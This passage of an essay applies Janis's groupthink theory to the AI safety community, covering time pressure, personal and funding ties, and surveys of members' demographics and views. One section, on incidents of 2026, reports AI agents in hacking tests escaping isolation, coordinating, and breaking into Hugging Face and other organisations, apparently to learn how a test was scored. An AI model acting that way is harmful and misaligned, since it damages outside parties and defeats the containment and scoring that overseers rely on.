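The threatened teams did not show the narrowing that Janis described. They listed as many alternatives and remembered as many facts as the other teams, and in the later experiment they spent longer on the task, about 26 minutes against 20. The threat they faced was also embarrassment rather than danger, so the closest parallel in AI safety is a group that has staked its reputation on a forecast or research programme and would look foolish if it failed. Turner and colleagues warn that outside experts and appointed critics can make groupthink worse if they further threaten a group's image. If this is right, contemptuous criticism of AI safety researchers could strengthen the habits that the critics object to.

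In 1991 the psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster found that group members judged a dissenter more harshly when the deadline for a decision was near, and that background noise had a similar effect. They attributed this to people under these conditions wanting to settle the question, which a dissenter keeps open. The finding is better evidence for Janis's worry than most of the experiments on cohesion, because it concerns how a group treats disagreement. It does not show that the groups decided badly, since a dissenter may be wrong.

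Stress may also make junior people defer. Foushee and Helmreich noted in 1988 that junior flight crew members are more reluctant to question the captain in an emergency, and sometimes keep useful information to themselves. Temperament seems to matter too. Esser reports that in a 1985 experiment he ran with Callaway and Marriott, groups of highly dominant people felt less anxious, voiced more disagreement and made better decisions than groups of less dominant people. A field full of people who argue confidently might therefore withstand pressure better than a group of timid students.

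Time pressure plays a smaller role in the historical evidence. In a 1991 study of the *Challenger* launch, Moorhead, Ference and Neck argued that the theory should give time pressure a more prominent place. But Esser points out that it did not predict groupthink in either McCauley's analysis or that of Tetlock's team. In *Antecedents of groupthink*, Schafer and Crichlow (1996) re-examined the 19 Cold War crises that Herek, Janis and Huth had scored, and found that faulty decision-making was associated with biased leadership and a lack of methodical procedures, but not with a recent failure.

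### Threats from outside and from within

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* that individuals, groups and organisations all react to a threat by taking in less information and concentrating control in fewer people. Both changes push them back towards what they already do best. Staw and his colleagues also noticed that every case on which Janis built his theory involved an external threat, so threat rather than cohesion may start groupthink.

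Their account predicts that members of a group will draw together, back their leaders and ignore unusual proposals when they blame a threat on something outside the group and believe they can win. If they blame the group's own failings or expect to lose, it predicts less cohesion, weaker support for leaders and more dissent. AI safety contains groups of both kinds. An independent institute that blames careless companies and thinks its research could still prevent a disaster would be expected to become more united. A safety team inside one of those companies would be expected to start arguing after its own safeguards have failed.

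Staw and colleagues thought rigidity could help or harm a group, depending on how much its situation had changed. Falling back on a proven method works well if the change is small, but it is dangerous if the change is so large that old methods no longer apply. Many AI safety researchers expect advanced AI to bring a change that large.

Their argument rests on a review of existing research, and much of the evidence about individuals dates from the 1940s and 1950s. Not all later tests support it. In *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams*, 40 teams made up of a leader, an expert and a member without power handled a simulated crisis. Members tended to name the expert as most influential when the expert was competent, and the leader when the expert was not. The teams usually made the right choice regardless of who had the most influence. These results are hard to reconcile with the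 idea that a crisis simply gives control to those at the top. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed four decades of work on the theory and complained that researchers often cite it without keeping to its assumptions. One of their main recommendations was to find out which kinds of threat produce rigidity.

*Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* reports three studies comparing people who felt threatened by a disagreement with people who felt challenged by it. In psychology, people feel "challenged" when a task is hard but they feel able to handle it. The threatened members clung more to their first opinions and processed information with more bias. This fits Janis's emphasis on hope, since two researchers can agree about how dangerous AI is but differ about whether they can do anything about it.

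### Urgency among AI safety researchers

Time pressure in the field shows most clearly in impatience with slow publication. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, Jacob Hilton says that someone who expects AI to take off within two years might conclude, "We can't be standing around writing." Hilton used to work at OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and compares three months at the frontier of AI to three years elsewhere.

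Hilton and Hobbhahn describe different reasons for hurrying. Hilton describes a belief about the future, which he does not say he shares. Hobbhahn describes how fast the field moves, which also affects researchers who do not fear AI. As Transformer notes, machine learning researchers of every kind post papers online before review. Skipping a journal is therefore weak evidence of stress.

Haste can also be reasonable, because outside criticism has to improve the work more when less time remains. Suppose a team expects to have two years of useful work left before AI overtakes it, and writing up a result properly takes one month. The month is worthwhile if criticism makes the other 23 months a little over 4 per cent more useful. For a team that expects to have ten years, the improvement has to be less than 1 per cent. The three months of waiting take less time away from research, because the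 team can keep working while reviewers read. Even on a short timeline, catching one serious mistake early could easily justify a month of writing.

Urgency probably does more damage when it affects whom people listen to. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his new team, told Transformer that choosing someone he already knew was much easier than checking a stranger. This is a sensible way to save time, but if every hurried team does it, the field becomes more insulated and its members more alike without anybody intending it. Stress would then strengthen two of the conditions that McCauley found to predict groupthink.

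Some members of the community have written openly about despair. Yudkowsky published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* on LessWrong on April Fools' Day 2022, but many readers took it seriously. He wrote that humanity was almost certain to fail and should at least try to improve its odds a little. This comes close to the loss of hope in Janis's theory. However, he also told readers not to comfort themselves by assuming that the problem will turn out to be conveniently easy, which is advice against defensive avoidance.

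Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, supplied better evidence of a narrowed search in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022). She argued that people who feared AI had given surprisingly little thought to slowing its development, and had often dismissed the idea as hopeless before examining it. A group that considers a technology potentially fatal but leaves an obvious response largely unexplored has one of the defects on Janis's list. Stress is only one possible cause of this neglect. Many of these people admired technology, worked with AI companies or thought that governments would never agree to a slowdown, and any of those could also have caused it.

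### A belief is not a deadline

Findings from laboratory studies of deadlines may not apply to short AI timelines. In the laboratory, an experimenter sets a deadline, everyone accepts it, and the pressure ends with the decision. The pressure from believing that AI will overtake people by a certain year can last for a decade, and people can get used to it. It also varies within a team, so one member may feel hurried while another does not.

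People can also revise their beliefs, and timeline forecasts have moved in both directions, as have the measurements behind them. METR estimates the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, measured by the time a skilled person needs to do them. In January 2026 it reported that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, much faster than over the longer record. In March it corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Forecasts from outside the community differ even more. In a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the expert panel's median date for AI that outperforms top professionals in nearly all non-physical work was 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

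A group can also create its own time pressure, whereas in laboratory studies the experimenter sets the deadline. Suppose the members of a grant panel come to believe, mostly from one another, that they have three years left. If a close deadline makes people impatient with dissent, they may be least patient with a member who says they have thirty. The panel would then treat its urgency as a fact about the world, even though part of it came from the members agreeing with one another. Members can guard against this by asking themselves and someone outside the panel which of their decisions would change if the timeline were ten times longer.

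### The incidents of 2026

Part of the threat became real in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's investigation, published in August, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

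Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic wrote the same month that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after further incidents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, according to the news agency ANI. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

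These events count against the idea that the community's members merely talked one another into their fear. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, so the first warning did not come from a group of worried researchers. Because outside events have confirmed part of the fear, critics cannot cite the fear itself as a symptom of groupthink. A group can still be right about a threat and handle it badly, as Kennedy's advisers could have done in the missile crisis.

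It is less clear what the events mean than that they happened. METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. Readers could disagree about whether that is an early version of an AI escaping human control or an extreme case of cheating on an exam. Transformer quotes researchers who had warned, before these incidents, that a small set of overlapping authors may over-interpret AI behaviour as "rogue" because they are sincerely worried. That the attack really happened does not refute this warning, because a group can interpret a real event in the way its members already expected to.

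The response to the incidents also fits Janis's prediction poorly. As the threat grew, the head of a leading company publicly proposed a slowdown, the option that Grace had found so neglected. The search for options seems to have widened, at least in public. It could narrow again around the new proposal, since a safety researcher at Anthropic may find it awkward to argue against something the chief executive has endorsed.

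The incidents probably put the most pressure on safety teams inside the companies. An independent researcher with short timelines can spend another month on a paper, but a team that has to say when paused training may resume faces a real deadline, and large sums of money depend on its answer. Kruglanski and Webster's findings apply more directly to these teams than to anyone else in the field. One could tell whether haste is distorting their decisions by checking how many safeguards they compared before restarting and what happened to anyone who argued for staying paused.

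## Personal ties in interviews and observation

A safety researcher who argues for keeping a model's training paused may be arguing with a friend or partner, and this is probably common in the San Francisco Bay Area. Transformer reports that it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher there without several close friends, co-workers or lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. Nobody has counted these ties. Most of the evidence about them, like Transformer's report, consists of the impressions of journalists, academic observers and members of the field.

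### The ties and how people know about them

Job moves are the easiest ties to check because they appear in public biographies. Transformer's main example is METR, which tests the leading companies' models. METR's founder and several of its researchers used to work at such companies. It has also hired people from Coefficient Giving, a leading funder, from Longview Philanthropy, another funder with links to EA, and from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee, founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. When the article appeared, he was head of safety at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, and was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

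Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these tensions in good faith, though the article adds that the ties at least look like conflicts of interest. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. This funding did not stop Transformer from publishing the example, but one article can't show what other writers have left out.

A conflict of interest is a different problem from groupthink. Suppose a funder's employee recommends a grant to an institute that a close friend runs. If she does it because she wants him to do well, the problem is favouritism, and a rule that she must leave the room would mostly solve it. But the colleagues who stay may know both of them, and may keep their doubts about the institute to themselves to avoid spoiling the mood. The rule doesn't prevent this kind of concurrence-seeking.

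According to Transformer, funders and researchers live and work in the same handful of buildings in a few cities. Two well-known workplaces in Berkeley are Constellation, an office where staff of several AI safety organisations work side by side, and Lighthaven, a conference venue that belongs to the organisation behind LessWrong. In *aog's Shortform*, a LessWrong contributor groups Constellation, Redwood, METR and Anthropic together as one intellectual "scene". In a shared office, each team has critics from other organisations nearby, but how much that reduces insulation depends on whether those critics start from different assumptions.

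The evidence is weakest for shared houses. Transformer writes that researchers, especially in EA and rationalist circles, sometimes live only with one another, but it gives no figures. High rents also lead Bay Area residents in many lines of work to share housing. Shared houses matter to Janis's theory because people who live together can have more to lose by objecting, as in the example of Ravi and Lena. They have even more to lose if a housemate is a friend of whoever will read the next grant application.

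### The study by Ahmed and colleagues

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the social effects of technology, first noticed the AI safety community as a graduate student at Berkeley. She kept meeting its members at AI events and thought they were tightly clustered but outside the mainstream. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she and her co-authors began their study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums of money into the field. They wanted to see what the money would do for a group that was already close-knit and had members in influential positions.

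The resulting paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, appeared in *First Monday* in 2024. In the sociology of science, an epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group decides what it knows. Ahmed and her colleagues examined four sites where they thought the field's culture was most visible: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

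They introduce the process with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a student society to find like-minded company, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with the other members, and follows the forums. Those discussions persuade her to make a career of reducing AI risks. She takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends her evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. By the time she is qualified to judge the arguments, she has gained her friends and her job through people who accept them.

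The forums also restrict who can post. To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must earn "significant trust" from existing members, according to Transformer. Working on AI alignment professionally is not enough. Such a rule is an easy way to keep out cranks, but it also means a critic needs the approval of the people she wants to criticise.

Forecasts and prizes can sustain a shared culture in less personal ways. If many members expect powerful AI by a certain date, they share a reason to change jobs or drop a slow project, even if they have never met. A prize draws in outsiders, but whoever sets the question and judges the entries also decides what counts as a good answer. A prize can instead weaken that culture if the judges reward the arguments that do most to change their minds.

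The study provides limited evidence about personal ties because none of its four sites is a friendship or a household, and most of the activity at them can take place between strangers. It therefore supports the idea that forums and papers can serve some of the functions of a meeting, an assumption needed to apply Janis's theory to a whole field. It does not show that members hold back doubts to please one another. Other sciences also have career services, prizes and places to discuss unfinished work, and without a comparison nobody can tell whether AI safety's versions produce more agreement.

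Ahmed and her colleagues stress that members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives them continuing influence over public debate about AI. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes further and credits the culture with driving much of today's research and policymaking. But new workplaces can also influence members. A member who takes a job in a university department or a ministry brings the community's ideas there, but also gains colleagues who have never heard of those ideas and may object to them.

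Ahmed also told Hendrix about computer science professors who had used money from Bankman-Fried's fund to buy themselves out of a term's teaching. They saw it as just another grant and had not looked into the beliefs behind it. Such professors would appear in any list of the community's funding ties, although they may have no social ties to it.

Like-minded colleagues also reviewed the study itself. It appeared in a special issue whose editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. Many of the papers had been hard to publish elsewhere, and earlier reviewers had often complained that they were too negative or generalised too much about a community. The editors took this as pressure not to criticise. They may be right, but anyone who distrusts sympathetic review in AI safety has the same reason to be careful with it here.

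A description of a culture also does not show how its members do their daily work. Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, announced a talk by Ahmed on a second project with the same colleagues, which studies the working practices of people in AI alignment. Watching how a team settles a disagreement would test Janis's theory more directly than reading its forum.

### What insiders told McLean

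For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked them, among other things, whether the community had made any big mistakes. Eight said it was too insular, and four said its members did not think enough for themselves.

The eight meant different things by insularity. Two said that the community had been too quick to dismiss AI ethicists, who study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. Two wanted more contact with universities, two thought that computer scientists undervalued other disciplines, and two objected to jargon that puts newcomers off. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law, gave an example of what the field misses. She said that many of its researchers treat "human values" as a list anyone could write from common sense, whereas social scientists see norms as something people create by interacting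 with one another.

Ajeya Cotra, who then led grantmaking on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, thought that some researchers, including those at MIRI, had been too secretive about their results. These researchers feared that publishing would help companies build more capable AI. As a result, hardly anyone with a different perspective could tell them where they had gone wrong. Of all the complaints, this one is closest to what Janis meant by insulation.

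Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that the insularity was deliberate. She thought the rationalists wanted to work only with people who saw things their way. She remembered some of them complaining that irrational newcomers were flooding in and that the field was less fun than it used to be.

The four who complained about a lack of independent thought were worried about deference to a few leaders, such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind spoke of "hero worship". Ole Jorgensen thought there were probably "lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". This fits Janis's view that members sincerely come to believe what the leader proposes. However, newcomers may also defer because a leader knows more than they do, and they can defer to someone they have never met after reading that person's book.

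The first four complaints in the table conflict with the other four. Acting on the first four would make the field more like conventional science and less alarming to outsiders, while acting on the others would make it more independent, more political and less friendly with the companies.

| Complaint | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Relies too much on theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Is too insular | 8 |
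| Pushes views that are too extreme or strange | 4 |
| Is wrong to call for a pause in AI development | 3 |
| Helped bring about the leading AI companies | 5 |
| Does not think independently enough | 4 |
| Is too close to those companies | 3 |
| Neglected the public and government policy | 3 |

The two halves can be consistent, since one person could want more contact with universities and less with OpenAI. But some respondents were probably complaining about other respondents, or about people who think like those respondents, which a group under the illusion of unanimity would not be expected to do. Respondents also disagreed about the technology. Seven expected the first AI with human-level abilities to resemble current language models, and four expected something quite different. Seven accepted to some degree the familiar story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two rejected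 it. McLean had expected less opposition to the standard views.

He chose people who were easy to reach and who varied in opinion, background and seniority, which may make disagreement look more common than it is. Nobody from MIRI took part, although several respondents criticised it, and all the respondents took the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously to some extent. He did not raise every topic with everyone, so the eight who mentioned insularity are a minimum for the group. Even in a random sample of 17, a count of eight would be compatible with anything from about a quarter to just over two-thirds of the field.

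The interviews are better evidence that respected insiders can criticise the field under their own names. One respondent was Adam Gleave, head of FAR.AI, the research organisation that published McLean's report. He said the community had quite possibly been harmful for the world. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research called the community "some random group of people" and saw no reason to expect good decisions from it. Gleave runs his own organisation, though, so he can make such remarks more easily than someone in the first month of a fellowship.

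### Liking the people and believing in the work

The experiments found that commitment to a task did no harm, but that liking between members may do harm in certain conditions. So it matters which of the two holds AI safety researchers together. Ahmed's interview contains the clearest testimony about liking. She told Hendrix that she kept meeting people in clothes with effective altruist slogans or logos who said, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." This closely fits the definition of social-emotional cohesion. But these were effective altruists in general who may not have worked on AI, and she did not count them.

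The remark can also be read in two ways. If people stay for the company while rejecting some of the ideas, they have a motive to keep quiet about their doubts. But they voiced those doubts to a researcher they knew was an outsider, and evidently did not think that belonging required complete agreement.

Task cohesion is clearer in aog's account, which distinguishes two main scenes by what their members think should be done. Members of the first, which includes MIRI, LessWrong and several campaign groups, think AI is very likely to cause a catastrophe and want to pause or stop its development. Members of the second, around Constellation and Anthropic, work on practical techniques for making present systems safer. McLean's respondents also talked mostly about research, strategy and influence. Elmore's memory of people who missed the fun is one of the few exceptions.

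The testimony therefore shows both kinds of cohesion. The couples, friendships and shared houses are evidence of liking, and the scenes and career choices are evidence of shared purpose. Many people probably feel both, but no source measures the overlap. A tie between two people also does not make a group cohesive. For example, a married couple at two organisations may work in teams whose other members barely know one another.

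### Whether the ties change judgments

Transformer describes one case in which ties may have affected what people work on. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a neural network's internal parts to work out what it is computing. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in this field "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. If he is right, a preference spread from a few admired people through a small social network.

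Others have explained the surge without appealing to admiration. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in a 2024 paper that students need advisers, funders need people to give grants to, and there is free pizza. Those incentives would draw people in even if they privately thought the approach was doomed. Or the approach may have looked promising, which would explain why McLean's respondents named it among the directions that excited them most.

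In the same interviews, some members of the network resisted the trend. Cotra, then a grantmaker, and Greenblatt, whose employer belongs to aog's second scene, wanted more effort to go into testing models from the outside relative to examining their internals. According to Transformer, Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of its interpretability work. Whatever caused the enthusiasm, personal ties did not prevent criticism of it or stop a large organisation from changing course.

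Testimony can't settle a case like this, because concurrence-seeking, incentives and honest agreement would all have produced the same surge. Telling them apart requires knowing people's opinions before they heard anyone else's. A funder could have each panel member score the proposals alone, then again after discussion. If the scores regularly move toward the opinion of the best-connected member, even when that member's early scores predict success no better than anyone else's, the ties are probably distorting the decisions.

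### The case for close ties

Defenders of the community point to the benefits of close ties. Transformer itself accepts that these ties allow the collaboration and exchange of information the field needs, and that a small group who worked almost alone for close to a decade would naturally know one another well. A researcher can show a friend a half-finished idea without worrying about looking foolish. This is consistent with the experiment in which groups of acquaintances pooled their separate clues better than strangers did.

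Personal ties also make it easier to judge people, as Alex Altair found when he chose members for his team. But a team that hires this way never learns what the strangers it passed over could have done, so it can't tell when the shortcut does more harm than good.

A bolder argument is that new ideas need close-knit groups. aog defends intellectual scenes because their members can develop ideas that seem odd to outsiders but make sense within a shared framework. One reader who commented on Transformer's article went further, calling insularity a precondition of excellence and citing Newton and Einstein. Both arguments rely mainly on successes, but many close-knit circles have presumably produced nothing of value and been forgotten. Aldag and Fuller found the same mistake in studies of groupthink, which relied mainly on failures.

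Another reader thought the article was a few years out of date. He wrote that training programmes used to recruit mostly among rationalists and effective altruists but now look elsewhere, and that one, BlueDot Impact, advertises on LinkedIn. He also doubted that universities would look better in a fair comparison. Academics marry one another so often that the difficulty of finding two jobs in one place has a name, the "two-body problem", and they have cliques too. The useful comparison for judging groupthink is how often, in each field, one friend or partner handles the other's grant or evaluation, and what the rules require of them when this happens. No source gives that figure for AI safety.

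Close ties make people's opinions less independent, even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose three colleagues check a safety test, and each has a 30 per cent chance of missing its main flaw. If they judge independently, the chance that all three miss it is just under 3 per cent. If they learned the subject together and share the assumption that hides the flaw, the chance could be close to 30 per cent, even though the author can still report that three people checked the test.

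Outside checks would reduce this risk but seem to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Navaie was the only coder, and with a sample this small, the true share of papers with such a check could be more than a quarter. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations at some length. Navaie also describes independent verification as limited in mainstream AI research. Fewer researchers there share houses with their critics, so friendship may have little to do with the lack of outside checks.

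## Surveys of how alike the members are

Colleagues who hardly know one another can still share the assumption that hides a flaw in a safety test, because they may all have learned it through the same education. Janis's condition of homogeneity covers social background and ideology. Background includes demography, such as sex, age and ethnicity, and the discipline in which people trained. Ideology includes politics and moral outlook. The components of each can vary separately. A team with a perfect balance of sexes and ethnic groups may consist entirely of computer scientists who learned about AI risk from the same book. Five young men may come from five disciplines and disagree about ethics.

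### What the surveys found

Nobody has a full list of AI safety researchers, so the surveys depend on volunteers. The largest is the EA Survey of the effective altruism movement, run by the think tank Rethink Priorities. Its 2024 round had 2,078 respondents, many of whom do not work on AI. Rethink Priorities warns that it cannot tell how well they represent the movement, and suspects that less committed members are less likely to answer. Participation has also dropped. In 2024, 1,916 people answered the question about gender, down from 3,245 in 2022.

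In the spring of 2024, AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 people working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. It found nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. It also surveyed about 250 effective altruists. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the results.

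| | Effective altruists (EA Survey) | Alignment researchers (AE Studio) |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,078 | About 125 |
| Women | 26% | About 10% |
| Age | Median 31 | Most under 30 |
| Left of centre | 70% | About 55% |
| Right of centre | 4.5% | About 3% (four people) |

One person who abandoned AE Studio's questionnaire suspected that it would mostly attract junior people with time to spare. The company replied that its respondents included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR, and that about 80 per cent had funding for their work. Recruitment through the forums is a more serious problem, because someone who works on safety at a large company and never reads LessWrong would not have seen the invitation. The survey therefore probably makes the field look more uniform than it is.

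LessWrong's own surveys are less stable. *2022 Survey Results* reports only 186 responses, compared with 3,083 in 2016. Libertarians were the largest political group in 2022, at 34 per cent. In the 2023 survey, in which 552 people gave their age, liberals were the largest group at 32 per cent and libertarians had fallen to 25 per cent. A change that large in one year probably reflects differences in who answered more than changes in people's views. The 2023 figures are not the latest, since LessWrong's *Surveys* lists further rounds in 2024 and 2025.

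A much larger group reads Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists. *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 respondents. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* gives their average age as 37.6, compared with 50.0 in a national survey of Americans. LessWrong's respondents in 2023 averaged 30.5. The rationalist community looks young in both the ACX and LessWrong surveys, but how young depends on whether one counts Astral Codex Ten's readers as members.

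### Comparison with AI research at large

Women make up a much smaller share of alignment researchers than of AI researchers overall. Hajibabaei, Schiffauerova and Ebadi (2022), in *Women, artificial intelligence, and key positions in collaboration networks*, found 30,771 women among 115,717 authors of AI papers from 2000 to 2019, or 27 per cent. The share among effective altruists is almost the same. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap for alignment researchers. If AE Studio's 125 respondents were a random sample, the true share of women would probably be between 6 and 17 per cent.

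However, the 27 per cent is a generous baseline. Hajibabaei and colleagues searched for any article that used terms such as "machine learning", so a hospital study that applied a standard method to patient records could count as AI research. They also inferred gender mainly from names and left out authors whose names were ambiguous. A newer count of people with AI jobs is probably a better comparison. In 2024 the Berlin think tank interface examined about 1.6 million AI professionals and estimated that 22 per cent were women, still about twice the share among alignment researchers.

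Part of the remaining gap comes from the disciplines that researchers come from. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, compared the interests of 719 applicants to two of its 2024 rounds who gave their gender. Men were more drawn to mechanistic interpretability, and women to AI governance and to research on how AI systems can cooperate. MATS suggested that this reflects the gender balance of the related disciplines, since men make up about 80 per cent of software engineering and physics but only about 40 per cent of the humanities. AE Studio surveyed technical researchers, so it left out the part of the field where women are most common. Applicants may differ from the people who are accepted, and recruitment since 2022 may have changed the mix again.

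AE Studio also found that women were more likely than men to want input from other disciplines, and less likely to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI. If that is true of the whole field, the shortage of women narrows its range of opinion. But only 10 per cent of the 125 respondents, about a dozen people, were women, so a few different answers could have reversed the result.

### Discipline

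There are few direct figures on what subjects safety researchers trained in. In AE Studio's survey, more than 55 per cent agreed that alignment should become more multidisciplinary. Respondents said it needed subjects such as psychology, neuroscience, law, sociology and philosophy, and one complained that computer scientists who "don't know much about human nature" dominated the field. Gillian Hadfield's complaint to McLean about "human values" gives an example of the kind of mistake this could cause.

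Published papers offer indirect evidence. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 that the models labelled as safety research, 94 per cent relied on automated metrics and eight papers mentioned race. Eleven per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of papers on AI ethics.

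The labeling method partly accounts for the contrast in subject matter. Each paper received exactly one label, and Silva defined ethics research as work on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination. A paper about a safety technique that discriminates would therefore tend to be labeled as ethics. This problem affects the finding about automated metrics less. That finding suggests that safety researchers seldom use interviews, field studies or experiments with people, although the same is true of much of mainstream machine learning. Many of the people who wrote these papers also have no tie to the AI safety community.

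### Politics and moral outlook

Both surveys found very few conservatives, but neither found that respondents belonged to a single political camp. About 45 per cent of the alignment researchers did not call themselves progressive, and some wrote in affiliations so unusual that AE Studio grouped them under "other". On questions about moral values, the alignment researchers scored low on respect for tradition and high on compassion, as the effective altruists did. The researchers' scores on liberty varied widely.

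The agreement is strongest in moral philosophy. In the 2019 EA Survey, 81 per cent of respondents leaned towards consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its results, compared with 23 per cent in a survey of professional philosophers. Some of this gap is harmless, because a movement devoted to doing the most good will attract people who judge acts by their results. But a grant panel of effective altruists may contain nobody who thinks some promises or rights should outweigh a better expected result.

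One LessWrong contributor has criticized what critics call the Berkeley bubble on political grounds. In a long public discussion about moving the community's headquarters, participants weighed walks, food delivery and the risk of tick bites, but according to the contributor, hardly anyone asked what kinds of people they would never meet if they stayed. The contributor argues that conservatives who care about the rule of law and economists who distrust central planning should be natural allies, since an AI more powerful than courts and voters would be the unaccountable ruler they have always feared, but that anyone in Berkeley who treated such people as equals could lose friends and status.

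This argument rests on impressions, as its author admits, and most of it is about gaining allies rather than understanding AI accurately. A community could fail to persuade conservatives and still understand AI well. The argument does bear on researchers' judgment when they have to predict how governments will behave. Someone who has never worked with a conservative official may badly misjudge which regulations such an official would accept.

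### How selection produces sameness

An essay against value alignment among EA members, written by a member of the movement and based on experience from 2015 to 2020, explained how the movement could become more uniform without anyone planning it. Hiring people who already agree saves time on arguments, but EA organisations had never clearly defined "value-aligned". They used it for anything from supporting EA to sharing a general worldview, which leaves recruiters free to judge candidates by how much they resemble existing members.

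Leaders fund and hire people who think like them, and staff move between their organisations. People who feel out of place leave or never apply. The remaining members welcome small disagreements, which reassure them that they are open to criticism, but they treat an objection to a central belief as a sign that the critic has not understood. Because the movement prizes intelligence, a newcomer puzzled by a leader's choice may keep quiet for fear of looking slow.

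Of these, only the newcomer's silence is concurrence-seeking, and modest preferences in hiring can produce agreement without it. Suppose half the people interested in AI safety hold a certain moral view, and that holding it makes a person 1.5 times as likely to get through each of three stages: a fellowship, a first job and a grant. After all three, people with the view outnumber the others by about 3.4 to one (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5) and make up 77 per cent of those left.

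The EA Survey offers a little evidence that departures affect how alike the members are. Rethink Priorities could not find 85 per cent of its right-of-centre 2022 respondents (67 of 79) in the 2024 data, compared with 75 per cent of those on the left. Some of the missing people may have skipped the survey or used a different email address, and 79 is a small group. But more than a quarter of the people on the left who answered both surveys had moved rightward, to the centre-left.

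The essay rests mainly on personal experience, and its author asked for better data on how people in the movement think. The author reported that other members had privately expressed the same worries but feared losing respect or funding if they spoke publicly. The author also allowed that members may agree about morality simply because consequentialism is correct. The hiring argument is strong in either case, because an organisation that hires people for sharing its values cannot find out that those values are wrong by asking only them.

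### Members who think they agree more than they do

AE Studio asked respondents what they believed and what they thought the community believed. Most alignment researchers did not expect AI with general human abilities within five years, but they predicted that their colleagues did. Effective altruists rated the promise of work on AI risk at 3.84 out of 5 on average, and guessed 4.43 for the movement as a whole. But alignment researchers accurately predicted which lines of research their colleagues favoured.

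These mistakes resemble the illusion of unanimity, one of Janis's symptoms of groupthink. A researcher with a moderate view of timelines may stay quiet because she thinks she is alone, even though most of her colleagues would agree with her. The survey answers date from 2024, and opinions about timelines have shifted since. But they show a weakness in treating homogeneity as the main danger, because people can defer to a consensus that does not exist. An anonymous poll before a meeting would correct this misperception much faster than a change in hiring.

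### Whether diverse teams do better

Since the experiments Esser reviewed never varied homogeneity, the best evidence comes from studies of workplace teams. Researchers usually separate demographic diversity from task-related diversity (differences in education, expertise and job function). In a 2007 meta-analysis, Sujin and Irwin Horwitz found that teams with more task-related diversity performed somewhat better, while demographic diversity made no significant difference.

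Later work has made even that contrast less certain. Van Dijk, van Engen and van Knippenberg argued in 2012 that it came partly from biased ratings, because demographic diversity looked worse when outside leaders judged a team than when researchers used objective measures. In 2024 Lukas Wallrich and colleagues published the largest meta-analysis so far, covering 2,638 results from 615 reports. Demographic, task-related and cognitive diversity were all associated with better performance on average, but every correlation was below .1, so diversity accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in team performance. The link was somewhat stronger for complex tasks and creative work.

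Safety research is complex and creative, so these averages may understate how much diversity could help. They also measure everyday performance, such as sales or a manager's rating. A team can do well on such measures for years while sharing a false belief that matters only in a crisis, the kind of failure Janis studied. Even so, nobody can infer from these results that a safety team will think badly because its members are mostly young men.

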